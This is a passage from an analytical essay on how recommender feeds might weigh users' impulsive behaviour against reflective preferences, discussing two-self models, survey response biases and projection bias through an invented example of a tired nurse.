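If the nurse's enjoyment is given no weight, the best feed has no moreishness. If it is given half weight, the best feed has a *p* of 0.5. If it is given full weight, the best of the feeds she would still open is the one that maximises engagement. Her behaviour is the same in all three cases, so no amount of data about her sessions could show which weight is right.

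Giving full weight to the impulsive self has the ugly consequence that the platform would do her good by drawing her into sessions she would refuse if she had the chance. At a *p* of 0.9, her enjoyment would be 12.6 and system 2 would lose 4, for a total of 8.6, which is higher than anything in the table. The platform could draw her in through sharing. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when friends share videos through other apps, a user can end up watching before system 2 has decided anything.

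A weight of zero is easier to defend than it first appears, because system 2 can value enjoyment too. Kleinberg and colleagues consider content that is both more moreish and more valuable to system 2, a combination they think is familiar from everyday experience. Suppose the nurse's *v̄* starts at 2 and increases by 0.8 for each unit of *p*. Her utility then rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero only when *p* is about 0.9 and she is watching more than 13 clips a night. So the model can count the pleasure of a funny clip if she endorses it.

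The model still leaves out pleasure that the user doesn't endorse. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that this pleasure shouldn't count, but whether it should is the question of authority that the regress of higher-order desires left open.

The assumption can affect practical decisions. In the model, a reminder to take a break is an item with low moreishness, low value and high span, and mixing items into a feed averages their parameters. Suppose an average of one in ten items in the nurse's feed is a break that has no value or appeal but leaves her wish for more clips intact. If *p* was 0.75, it falls to 0.675, while *q* rises to 0.82 and *v̄* falls to 1.8. Her E[*S*] rises from 2 to about 2.4, and her enjoyment falls from 6 to about 5.2. The breaks make her better off only if enjoyment is weighted below about 0.43.

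Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out what kind of content a platform has, rather than ranking everything by survey answers, which are far scarcer than behavioural data. The platform could ask the nurse how long she wants to spend on the app, for example, and a gap between the five clips she wants and the eight she watches would be a sign of moreishness. They warn against simply minimising that gap, since people who never open the app have no regrets about it. The proposal avoids some of the trouble with predicting an answer for every item, but it assumes that the reflective answer is the correct one. The model also assumes that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them, although people in one state often misjudge what they will want in another.

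### Enrichment and temptation

At a conference in September 2025, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, presented a recommender designed to help users overcome temptation. Their model draws on the one from 2022, but it concerns which items people choose, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues were interested in how long people stay. It also does without the two selves. Each item has some enrichment, which is its inherent value to a particular user, and some temptation, which is its immediate appeal to her. She picks the option with the highest choice score:

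Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and a low value means she chooses mostly according to temptation. Her options always include something off the platform.

A recommender that showed people only the most enriching items would often fail, because recommending something doesn't make anyone watch it. Anwar and colleagues therefore maximise the enrichment of whatever the user ends up choosing, on or off the platform. One of the researchers, for example, ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

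With invented scores and a λ of 0.4, the nurse's options might look like this:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Renovation clip | 5 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Scrolling on a rival app | 2 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Going to bed | 8 | 3 | 5.0 |

Suppose that on Monday her only alternative is the rival app. If the platform recommends the documentary, she leaves for the rival and gets an enrichment of 2, so the clip, which gives her 5, is the better recommendation. On Tuesday her alternative is going to bed. If the platform recommends the clip, she stays up and loses 3 units of enrichment, whereas she would go to sleep if it recommended the documentary or nothing. The platform would therefore choose wrongly on Monday if it ranked by enrichment alone, and on Tuesday if it ranked by choice score alone.

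This is a practical objection to relying only on reflective preferences, and it holds even if the platform measures them perfectly. Anwar and colleagues report that their recommender outperformed those based on revealed preferences and those based only on enrichment, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They say the approach suits services like YouTube and Netflix better than social networks, where people take in each post almost as soon as it appears.

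But the result depends on what enrichment is, and Anwar and colleagues deliberately leave that open. It is whatever users "genuinely wish to optimize", which could be their stated preferences, their long-term benefit or something else of intrinsic value. This makes the model flexible, but these definitions can produce different scores for the same clip. The score of 5 might come from the nurse's plans on Sunday. At bedtime she might give the clip a 9, and then the platform should recommend it on both nights.

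Anwar and colleagues estimate enrichment from data by assuming that it influences people's ratings more than it does their choices, because rating something usually takes more deliberation. That is plausible about how people rate films, but it doesn't show that the more deliberate judgment is the better measure of how well someone's evening went. Testing the recommender by the enrichment it delivers can't show that either.

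### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Later work still assumes that each user has a single set of true preferences. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) compares ways of recommending leisure trips to 250 simulated city residents. Its benchmark is a hypothetical "oracle" recommender that knows each resident's true preferences perfectly, including how much they value time and money. This makes sense in a simulation because the researchers wrote those preferences into the program, but no one has specified a real user's preferences in this way.

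Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people have a complete set of true preferences. They criticise a method in behavioural economics that they call preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Economists who use this method treat inconsistency in someone's choices as a mistake. They try to reconstruct what she would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, and they measure her welfare by how far she gets it.

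Infante and colleagues argue that this method implicitly treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a shell of ordinary human psychology, which distorts what the agent learns and does. Economists have studied the shell in detail but have not explained how the agent reasons or why its reasoning would produce consistent preferences. Infante and colleagues say that this kind of agency has no known psychological foundation.

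They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two companies sell the same electricity and a household picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can safely say it would prefer to pay less. But most inconsistencies can't be judged against such an objective standard. In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had just been given the same mug and were asked their selling price valued it at $7.12. Being given a mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as much, so the difference seems irrational, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

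Infante and colleagues illustrate the point with Joe, who takes cake or fruit at a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. To find out what he really prefers, we might imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a computer's memory. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But unless there is a correct way to trade health against enjoyment, he may be unable to conclude that either is better overall. He still feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by following it. If we insist that a rational person must rank the two, he might have to make up a ranking, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

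The example applies to recommenders because their rankings control prominence. The nurse might watch a documentary or a renovation clip, whichever is at the top of her feed, and be content either way. If careful thought would not lead her to rank one above the other, the platform has no hidden preference to discover, and the order it chooses determines what she watches.

Context can also affect the numbers in the two-self model. Suppose the nurse's answers imply a *v̄* of 2 when a survey opens with a reminder of how hard she has worked, and 1.5 when it opens with a reminder of how little she reads. With *p* at 0.75, her expected utility is 2 on one set of answers and −0.5 on the other, so the platform couldn't tell whether she was better off with the app or without it.

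Infante and colleagues doubt that the inner rational agent can be found in System 2, the slow, reflective system described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They argue that System 2 evolved later than the automatic System 1 and seems mainly to help it with difficult problems. They see no reason to expect that System 2 could generate a full set of consistent preferences by itself. This does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues, who use the names only as labels and say that they do not rely on the psychology. But the system 2 in their model is very similar to the inner rational agent, because it has stable values, plans ahead and holds the only preferences that count.

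Infante and colleagues think that dividing a person into a far-sighted self and a short-sighted one may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails, but they are more sceptical of doing so for everyday inconsistencies. This distinction helps in judging feeds. A nurse who merely gives different answers on different days is more like Joe, but one who decides every night to stop after five clips, watches eight and regrets it resembles the drug user. So do many of the people who set binding limits on their phones in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment.

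### Purifying preferences without an inner agent

Defenders of purification deny that they need to assume an inner agent. Suppose the nurse cares about her sleep, knows that watching clips until 2 a.m. ruins it, and every morning regrets having stayed up. It seems reasonable to say she would prefer to stop earlier if she were thinking clearly. We reach this conclusion by comparing her choice with her other attitudes, without assuming a perfect reasoner inside her head.

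A more general version of this reply distinguishes two ideas of rationality. On the first, a preference is rational if the right kind of reasoning produced it, which seems to require something in the person that can reason that way. On the second, a person is rational if her attitudes fit together, however she came by them. Her purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes met certain standards of consistency. The ideal reasoner is then a standard we apply to her from outside, so psychologists don't have to find such a reasoner in her mind.

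The reply answers the charge that purification depends on bad psychology, but it is less successful against the problem of Joe's lunch, because there are often many ways to make preferences consistent. Suppose the nurse prefers clips to documentaries, documentaries to news and news to clips. Reversing any one of these preferences would remove the inconsistency, but each reversal would put a different item at the top of her feed. The platform needs something besides consistency to decide which preference to change.

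If a platform asks the nurse to reconcile her answers, she may form a new preference rather than reveal one she already had. Infante and colleagues discuss the statistician Leonard Savage, who found that his preferences between gambles violated his theory of rational choice. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Savage redescribed all the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered lottery tickets, reversed his second preference and said that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues accept that he reached a consistent position he could live with, but see no reason to think it was the only correct one.

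As Infante and colleagues report, Hausman denies that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well, even when the preferences are rational and informed. He thinks preferences are usually good evidence of what benefits people, so long as people are choosing for their own good, know the relevant facts and are not subject to distortions such as inattention or addiction. A platform that took this view wouldn't need a complete ranking of everything the nurse might watch. It could act on her complaint about lost sleep, where the evidence of what benefits her is strong, and leave her to choose between clips and documentaries, where the evidence is weak.

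Infante and colleagues would also allow regularisation, which means tidying inconsistent data to fit a model without claiming to have found the truth behind it. For example, an economist who studies unemployment might have to assign one home address to a person who has two. This is useful but somewhat arbitrary, and nobody would claim it reveals a fact the person had missed. A platform could treat its prediction of what the nurse wants on reflection in the same way. But it would then have to stop claiming that the feed shows her what she really wants, which is much of the appeal of reflective ranking.

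### Whether clicks do any better

Khosrowi and Beck argue that recommenders lack a normative foundation because recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. They say most of this research has no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare, only vague references to economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted. They also question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare, and they outline an interdisciplinary research programme to supply the missing foundation.

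If the critique of purification is right, it weakens the case for ranking by clicks at least as much as the case for ranking by reflection. Ranking by clicks relies on inferring preferences from choices, which Morewedge and colleagues questioned. Ranking by reflection instead relies on inferring them from answers, plans or later judgments, and both methods still have to infer welfare from preferences. Context dependence is also a bigger problem for clicks, because the platform arranges the context in which users click. The critique therefore supports ranking by clicks no more than the regress did.

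Someone could still defend ranking by clicks without mentioning welfare. Infante and colleagues favour looking for a standard that respects people's choices without appealing to underlying preferences, and cite Sugden's earlier proposal to judge policies by the opportunities they give people to choose. But a feed narrows the options before the user chooses anything, and the nurse never decided how it should do that when she clicked on clips. Concern for her opportunities therefore seems to be a better argument for letting her set how much weight the feed gives her survey answers, and change that weight after a late shift, than for a feed that simply follows her clicks.

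## How survey answers drift toward what sounds good

A platform that gives the nurse's reflective preferences some weight still has only her own account of them. Suppose it asks her, between two videos, whether she would like to see more long news reports, and she taps "yes". She may want them, or she may just be giving the answer she thinks a well-informed adult would give. If many users say "yes" for the second reason, a feed ranked on their answers will show them more news than they want. The platform's satisfaction surveys may not reveal the mistake, because users answer those in the same way.

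### Why people give flattering answers

The nurse might say yes to impress whoever reads her answer, knowing that she is exaggerating. Psychologists call this impression management. Or she might have convinced herself that she follows the news closely, even though her viewing history contradicts it. This is self-deception, and social desirability bias includes both. She might also know that she seldom watches the news, hope to become someone who does, and answer as that person would. Her answer is then sincere, but because of this aspiration bias, it will probably be too high if the platform treats it as a forecast of how much she will value news reports.

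*Two-component models of socially desirable responding* supports the distinction between impression management and self-deception. In a statistical analysis, the questionnaires that psychologists commonly use to detect flattering answers fell mainly into these two groups. When people answered publicly rather than anonymously, scores rose most on the impression management questionnaires. Later studies have found the division less clear, since self-deception scores can also rise when people have more reason to present themselves well.

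Privacy should mainly reduce impression management. People who have misled themselves will give the same answer when nobody is watching, and people's hopes for themselves don't depend on who reads the form.

The paper recommends correcting personality questionnaires for impression management but not for self-deception. A platform faces a similar choice about aspiration. If it wants to predict which videos the nurse will be glad to have watched, her aspiration is a source of error. But if it has asked what she would ideally want, correcting for aspiration would remove what the platform set out to measure.

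### How a small bias can change the order

A simple model shows when flattering answers would mislead a recommender:

Reported value = considered value + *b* × respectability + noise

Considered value is how much the nurse would value an item after thinking honestly about it. Respectability is how good it sounds to want the item, and *b* is how strongly that affects her answer. Noise is everything that varies at random from one answer to the next. In this invented case, noise is left out:

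| | Renovation clips | News report |
|---|---|---|
| Considered value | 6 | 5 |
| Respectability | 0 | 3 |
| Reported value if *b* = 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Reported value if *b* = 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Reported value if *b* = 0 and she adds 2 to every answer | 8 | 7 |

She actually prefers the clips, but a *b* of 0.5 puts the report first. The order changes once *b* exceeds one third, the gap in considered value (1) divided by the gap in respectability (3). Adding 2 to every answer doesn't change the ranking, which depends only on the differences between items. So a slight preference for sounding serious can do a lot of harm, even though general politeness towards the platform does little.

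A uniform bias does matter if the scale has a top. On a scale that ends at 7, adding 2 would give both items a 7, and the platform could no longer tell which she preferred. Real surveys have this problem. Several participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales.

Collecting more answers reduces noise but not bias. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 2, the platform could use 10,000 answers about each item to measure the reported gap of 0.5 to within about 0.06. It would then wrongly conclude, with near certainty, that people like the nurse preferred the report.

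Privacy solves the problem only if enough of *b* comes from impression management. If impression management accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5, a fully private survey lowers *b* to 0.3, the report scores 5.9, and the clips come first again. If it accounts for only 0.1, the report scores 6.2 and stays ahead.

### Checking what people report against records

Researchers can't observe considered value, so they have mostly tested survey answers about matters that leave a record. In *The Immensely Inflated News Audience*, Prior (2009) compared Americans' reports of their television viewing with meter data. A national survey in 2000 asked people how many days in the past week they had watched the national network news. Prior converted their answers into a daily audience and compared it with figures from the ratings company Nielsen, which had meters in about 5,000 households.

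The survey implied a nightly audience of 85 to 110 million for most of the year, whereas Nielsen measured 30 to 35 million on an average weekday. People pressed a button on Nielsen's meter to record that they were watching. Forgotten presses don't explain the gap, because reports were still 2.6 times too high in homes with one resident, where the meter needed no button.

The exaggeration also varied by age. About 35 percent of people aged 18 to 34 reported watching the news on a given day, but Nielsen measured less than 5 percent. People aged 55 and over overstated their viewing by a factor of two. Someone over 55 who reported watching on three days had probably watched more news than someone under 35 who reported five. A recommender that learned from such answers across all its users would probably overestimate interest in news, especially among young people.

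In *Improving Media Effects Research through Better Measurement of News Exposure*, Prior found evidence against the idea that people claim to watch the news because it sounds good. Interviewers telephoned 916 people and asked a third of them directly whether they had watched a television news programme the day before, and 66 percent said yes. Another third heard a list of four activities, such as having a cup of coffee and taking a shower, and said only how many they had done. The rest heard the same list with watching the news added. Nobody in the two list groups had to admit to skipping the news. They averaged 2.55 activities on the shorter list and 3.26 on the longer one, and the difference implies that 71 percent had watched the news. If people had been lying to impress the interviewer, the direct question should have produced the higher figure.

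With only about 300 people in each group, the method would miss a small effect. It also detects only impression management, because people who had deceived themselves about following the news would still count it among their activities.

Prior next tested whether people had been careless. Asking them to think for at least 15 seconds did not lower their reports, which averaged 4.9 days a week, compared with 4.7 for people not given this instruction. A reminder that few Americans watch the network news lowered reports by about half a day from an average of 2.6. A reminder that many Americans watch it also lowered reports, though it should have raised them if people were trying to fit in. Prior concluded that people can't remember each occasion and make poor estimates instead, and that both reminders helped by prompting them to compare themselves with others.

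This is partly good news for advocates of reflective ranking, because a question about a video the nurse has just seen doesn't require her to count anything. But Prior suggests that people who are interested in politics take that interest as a sign that they watch more news than they can recall. The nurse could similarly estimate her wishes from her picture of herself. That would bias her answers towards respectable items even though she wasn't trying to impress anyone.

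Phones and computers now record use directly, which has allowed many more comparisons between reported and logged use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital...* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 of them from 44 studies with about 52,000 participants. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, so reports accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation in logs. In a separate set of 49 comparisons of averages, only three reported averages were within 5 percent of the logged average.

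Reports were too high in 23 comparisons and too low in another 23. Pooled, they were 21 percent too high, but the margin of error ran from 6 percent too low to 54 percent too high. People are more often embarrassed by heavy phone use than proud of it, so we would expect those who wanted to look good to underreport it. But overreporting was just as common, so wanting to look good can't be the whole explanation. Logs also have errors, as Parry and colleagues acknowledge, and some count an app running in the background as active use.

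All these studies test reports of behaviour, which a meter can check. A meter can't check whether the nurse really wishes she had watched the news on the five nights she missed it. But the studies do show that people often misjudge their own habits, which makes wishes based on those judgments less reliable. If the nurse wrongly thinks she already watches plenty of news, for example, she may ask for less than she would if she knew how little she watched.

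Newer research from TikTok comes closer to testing opinions about particular items. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes surveys in the app's main feed, including one that asks whether a video is suitable for the platform and, if not, why. The paper reports that the problems users named correlated strongly with the platform's own safety monitoring. After TikTok began using predicted survey answers in its ranking, reports of videos fell by 1.75 percent and dislikes by 2.57 percent. Users report and dislike videos without being asked, so the survey answers were evidently informative. But disapproving of a sexually suggestive video also sounds good, and the monitoring may share that disapproval. The results don't show whether viewers who called such videos unsuitable would, on reflection, have wanted fewer of them.

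### Wording, haste and answers made up on the spot

The wording of a question affects how much respectability counts in the answer. Cunningham and colleagues write that participants in the workshop reported large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" The nurse could honestly answer yes to the first and no to the second about the same renovation clip. In the model, the second question has a much higher *b* because it is more or less directly about respectability. If a platform used her answer to the second question to decide what she would like to see, it would be treating her opinion about what is good for society as a preference about what to watch that evening.

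"Is this post worth your time?" avoids that problem, but it doesn't separate the acceptable from the excellent, because most things people choose to watch are worth a little of their time. YouTube has tried a scale that allows finer distinctions among good videos, with the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

Because wording matters so much, whoever chooses it can influence the result. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have tried different questions to find ones whose answers match their existing measures of quality, and note that a platform could use an innocuous question to justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. There may be good reasons to show people less misinformation, but if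 a company picks a question because it gives the result the company wanted, the answers are weak evidence that users asked for the change.

People who rush through a survey can also seem to be giving answers meant to please. *Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (2023) examined ratings from a two-question survey about remote meetings, in which people gave suspiciously many top scores. When the researchers removed responses completed in under four seconds, the share of people giving the top score on both questions fell by 14 percentage points. The people who answered that quickly may have only wanted to close the survey. A platform that mistook their haste for a wish to please might make the survey more private, when making it shorter or less frequent would help more.

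Some answers may not report an existing preference. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people judge an object differently when they compare it with an alternative than when they judge it alone. The nurse may think about staying informed when she is asked only about news reports, but about how tired she is when she is asked to choose between a report and a clip. Both answers may be honest, and she may have had no view until the question brought one of these considerations to mind. This is a harder problem than bias, because bias in the model distorts a considered value, and she may not have one.

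### Who answers

Most people ignore surveys, so a platform also has to worry about whether those who answer resemble those who don't. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) defines non-response bias as the difference between the whole population's average and the respondents' average. It gives an example in which about 0.6 percent of people answered a survey inside a product. If those people gave an average score of 4.5 and everyone else would have given 3.5, the true average would be about 3.51, and the survey's average would be almost a full point too high.

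Evidence suggests that satisfied people answer surveys more often. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google found that users of a large recommender answered about 2 percent of satisfaction surveys, and that response rates rose with the scores people gave. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used a model trained on rated conversations with a chat service to estimate satisfaction in the unrated ones. Most people who left no rating were estimated to be dissatisfied, unlike those who left one. This estimate is reliable only if the same words indicate the same level of satisfaction whether or not a customer leaves a rating.

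Google's remedy was to give more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. Suppose 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users each see a survey about a video. Three percent of the heavy users respond, and 24 of their 30 answers are favourable. One percent of the light users respond, and 4 of their 10 answers are favourable. A simple count gives 28 favourable answers out of 40, or 70 percent. Dividing each answer by its group's response rate makes a heavy user's answer count for about 33 people and a light user's for 100, which lowers the favourable share to 60 percent.

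Christakopoulou and colleagues trained one model to predict both the score and the chance of a response, and capped the weights so that a few rare answers would not dominate. In a live test, the new ranking led to fewer dissatisfying experiences, with the largest improvement among people who rarely answered. Yu and colleagues used the same method at TikTok.

The method works only if the light users who answer resemble those who don't. If the system has the same data on two light users, but only the one who enjoyed the video replies, the weights can't recover the other's opinion. Weighting also doesn't change *b*, so an exaggerated answer from a light user now counts 100 times.

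*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that a randomised experiment does not remove the problem either, because answering the survey is still optional. If a new feed annoys some users so much that they skip the survey, the average score among those who still answer could rise.

Surveys are also hardest to collect from the people they would be most useful for. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building...* (2025) describes a research platform whose designers wanted surveys partly to learn about "passive" users, who leave few other signs of satisfaction. The designers kept their weekly surveys short, but very few people took part.

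### Why a gap between answers and viewing proves little

If a nurse asks for news in a survey but watches clips, the mismatch alone doesn't show whether her answer was sincere. A critic of surveys might conclude that she only said what sounded good, which assumes that her viewing reveals what she values. Advocates of ranking by such answers dispute that assumption, but they can't simply assume that her answer is true and that the clips tempted her.

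Suppose her viewing makes it look as if she values the clips 3 points more than the report, while her answers put the report ahead by 0.5. Viewing reflects considered value plus temptation, and answers reflect considered value plus respectability. Each row of this table would produce both results:

| Considered value of clips compared with the report | Extra temptation of clips | Extra credit the report gets for sounding good |
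|---|---|---|
| 3 higher | 0 | 3.5 |
| 1 higher | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 lower | 3.5 | 0 |

In the top row, her clicks are accurate and her answers are pretence or aspiration, while in the bottom row, her answers are accurate and her clicks all come from temptation. Collecting more clicks and answers of the same kind would not show which row is correct. Franklin and colleagues make a similar point, citing a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't infer both how rational someone is and what she prefers without making assumptions about how she ought to choose.

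Engagement can contain respectability bias too. Likes, comments and shares are often visible to other people, while survey answers usually aren't, so people have more reason to try to look good when they share a news report than when they rate one. The simplified ranking formula gives a share ten times the weight of a like. Clicks also come disproportionately from a small fraction of users, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, whereas a platform can at least send surveys to randomly chosen users.

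There is also some evidence that users don't always ask for the more serious item. In a Twitter experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people were less keen to see extra political tweets than extra tweets of other kinds.

### Better questions

Asking people privately seems to reduce this drift on some topics. Prior cites a study in which people exaggerated their voter turnout on the telephone but not on a computer screen. Surveys in a feed have no interviewer, so they may already avoid much of the pressure to give answers that sound good, although the nurse may still feel some because she knows that the company keeps her answers.

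A platform could use the list method to measure the pressure that remains. It would ask one random group directly whether they wanted more news, and have two other groups count how many statements on a list they agreed with. If 70 percent said yes directly and the list counts implied 55 percent, impression management would account for about 15 percentage points. The method gives only group averages, so it couldn't correct the nurse's answer, but it could show which kinds of content people exaggerate about.

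Indirect questions, such as what "people like you" would want to see, may make it easier to answer honestly, but the nurse may be wrong about other people or think of herself as an exception.

Comparisons help most when the items are equally respectable. If the platform asks the nurse to choose between two news reports, or between two renovation clips, the respectability term is the same for both items and cancels out, so her answer reflects only her considered values and some noise. A platform could reasonably rely on survey answers to order items within a category and be more cautious about using them to decide how much of each category to show. That would limit the damage from bias, but advocates of reflective ranking most want to use surveys to decide between news and clips.

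### Telling aspiration from pretence

To decide how much news to show, a platform would need to know why the nurse asked for it. A watchlist wouldn't tell it much, since adding a documentary costs nothing and may be as aspirational as any survey answer. It could learn more by changing her circumstances and seeing whether her request changes. Each explanation of her answer predicts a different pattern:

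| Why she asks for more news | If she can answer privately | If she first sees her own viewing record | If she gets the news and a private way to turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression management | Asks for less | Little change | Turns it off |
| Self-deception | Little change | Revises her view of herself, and perhaps her request | Is surprised by how little she watches |
| Aspiration | Little change | Still asks for more | Keeps it on, even if she often skips it |

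These are predictions rather than findings, and people will often have mixed motives. Showing the nurse her viewing record is probably the most informative of the three tests, because it corrects a mistaken belief about her habits without telling her what she ought to want. If she learns that she has finished two reports in three months and still asks for more, she can't be relying on that belief. Her request may still overstate how much she will enjoy the reports, but the platform has good reason to treat it as something she wants for herself.

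The off switch is harder to interpret. If she uses it at one in the morning, she may be dropping a pretence, or she may be giving in to the temptation she wanted the news to displace. A platform could delay the switch until the next day and ask her to confirm it then. If she confirms after a night's sleep, temptation is a less likely explanation.

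## How people in one state misjudge what they will want in another

A platform that makes the nurse wait overnight before it turns off her news reports is using her rested judgment to check her tired one. That only works if she knows, when rested, what a tired evening is like. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) takes up an argument by the economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues that people are bad at imagining themselves in a different state. Hunger, fear, sexual arousal and fatigue can change what someone wants within hours, and imagining oneself in another state may be as hard as understanding another person's feelings. The resulting error is called the hot–cold empathy gap. People in a cold state, who are calm, fed and rested, underestimate how much a hot state will affect them, and people in a hot state find it hard to imagine how they will feel once it passes.

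Misjudging what one will want in another state, unlike wanting to look good, can distort the answers of a user who is honest, replies in private and knows what she has watched.

### A formula for the error

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, reviewed studies of illness, ownership and hunger. They concluded that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. Their predictions therefore fall somewhere between what they want now and what they will want later:

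Predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

Here α is between 0 and 1. At 0, people predict their future tastes correctly, and at 1, they assume they will always want what they want now. Suppose the nurse has an α of 0.6 and these invented values:

| | News report | Renovation clips |
|---|---|---|
| Value when she is tired | 2 | 7 |
| Value when she is rested | 8 | 3 |
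| Rested prediction for a tired evening | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Tired prediction for a rested Sunday | 4.4 | 5.4 |

If she answers a survey on a rested morning about what she will want on tired evenings, she predicts that the report will be worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6 and asks for it, though she will prefer the clips. If she saves something late at night for a free Sunday, she picks clips, though she will prefer the report. A feed built on her morning answers would therefore show her too much news after work, and one built on the channels she follows at midnight would show her too many kitchen clips at the weekend.

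In this example she is wrong only if α is above 0.5, because her preferences are equally strong in both states. Suppose that when rested she prefers the report only slightly, by 8 to 6. Her morning answer about tired evenings is then wrong only if α is above 0.71, but her midnight choice for Sunday is wrong if α is above 0.29. The stronger preference tends to distort her predictions about the state in which her preference is weaker. If a user had strong preferences at noon and mild ones at midnight, her survey answers would be less reliable than her midnight choices.

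Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is too simple to be a general definition. It gives a person the same α in every state, but someone might predict her hunger well just after eating and be unable to predict feeling full when she is hungry. Likewise, the tired nurse may be worse at imagining Sunday than the rested nurse is at imagining a late shift.

Calm people can also be too lenient with themselves. In the model, a person's state includes her habits, so projection bias leads her to underestimate how strong a habit will become. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey of high-school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day. Only 15 percent thought they might still be smoking in five years, but 42 percent were. The economists concede that overconfidence about self-control may explain some of the gap. If the nurse had said before she installed the app that a few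 clips a night would do no harm, her answer would have been reflective but quite possibly wrong, because she had not yet formed the habit.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen offered 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam a free snack for the following week, without revealing that it was an experiment. They asked them to choose in advance between fruit and less healthy snacks such as chocolate bars and crisps. Some people chose right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. Within each group, some would receive the snack after lunch and others late in the afternoon. A week later the researchers came back at the promised time, denied knowing what anyone had picked, and let everyone choose again.

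| State when choosing ahead | State when the snack arrived | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Chose an unhealthy snack on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Satisfied | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Satisfied | 42% | 82% |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 26% | 70% |

The last column follows from the rates at which Read and van Leeuwen say people switched.

The first two groups were choosing for the same time of day, but their advance choices differed by 22 points depending on when the researchers asked. For a snack after lunch, the difference was 16 points. Hunger at the time of asking evidently affected people's choice of a snack a week away, though it should have been irrelevant.

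Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the advance choices in the first and last rows as true preferences, since nobody in those groups had to imagine a different state. On that reading, going from satisfied to hungry raises demand for unhealthy snacks by 52 points, and going from hungry to satisfied lowers it by the same amount. Satisfied people anticipated 30 points of the rise, and hungry people anticipated 36 points of the fall. Treating these shares as utilities, which is crude, gives an α of about 0.4 for the satisfied people and 0.3 for the hungry ones.

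That is lower than the 0.6 in the nurse's example, and at 0.4 she would have chosen correctly both times. Her morning prediction for a tired evening would have been 4.4 for the report and 5.4 for the clips. The snack experiment therefore supports a moderate bias. Such a bias would mislead people who care much more about the choice in one state than in the other, but many survey answers would still rank the options correctly.

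Even this estimate depends on which choices we take as the standard. On the day, 90 percent of the hungry people and 76 percent of the satisfied people took an unhealthy snack, a difference of only 14 points. If we use those choices, people underestimated how much they would want chocolate and crisps in either state, not how much hunger would change them. The time of day also complicates the result, since people in the late afternoon had worked all day and may have been tired as well as hungry.

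An experiment on curiosity is closer to what happens in a feed. As Read and van Leeuwen describe it, Loewenstein, Prelec and Shatto offered people a choice between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general-knowledge quiz. People who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than people who chose afterwards, so those who chose early seem to have underestimated how much they would want the answers. The nurse may make the same mistake when she tells a survey at noon that she doesn't care how a stranger's kitchen turned out, because she hasn't yet watched the first half of the video and become curious about the rest.

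People may rarely think about how curious they will be, but experience doesn't seem to remove the gap. Office workers get hungry every day and still misjudge what they will want when their hunger changes. Loewenstein and colleagues also cite a study in which heroin addicts chose between extra cash and an extra dose of a maintenance drug, which they would receive at a visit five days later. Those who chose just before taking their regular dose valued the extra one almost twice as highly as those who chose just after. Similarly, a nurse with years of late shifts could still misjudge how the next one will affect what they want.

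### Changing one's mind without having been wrong

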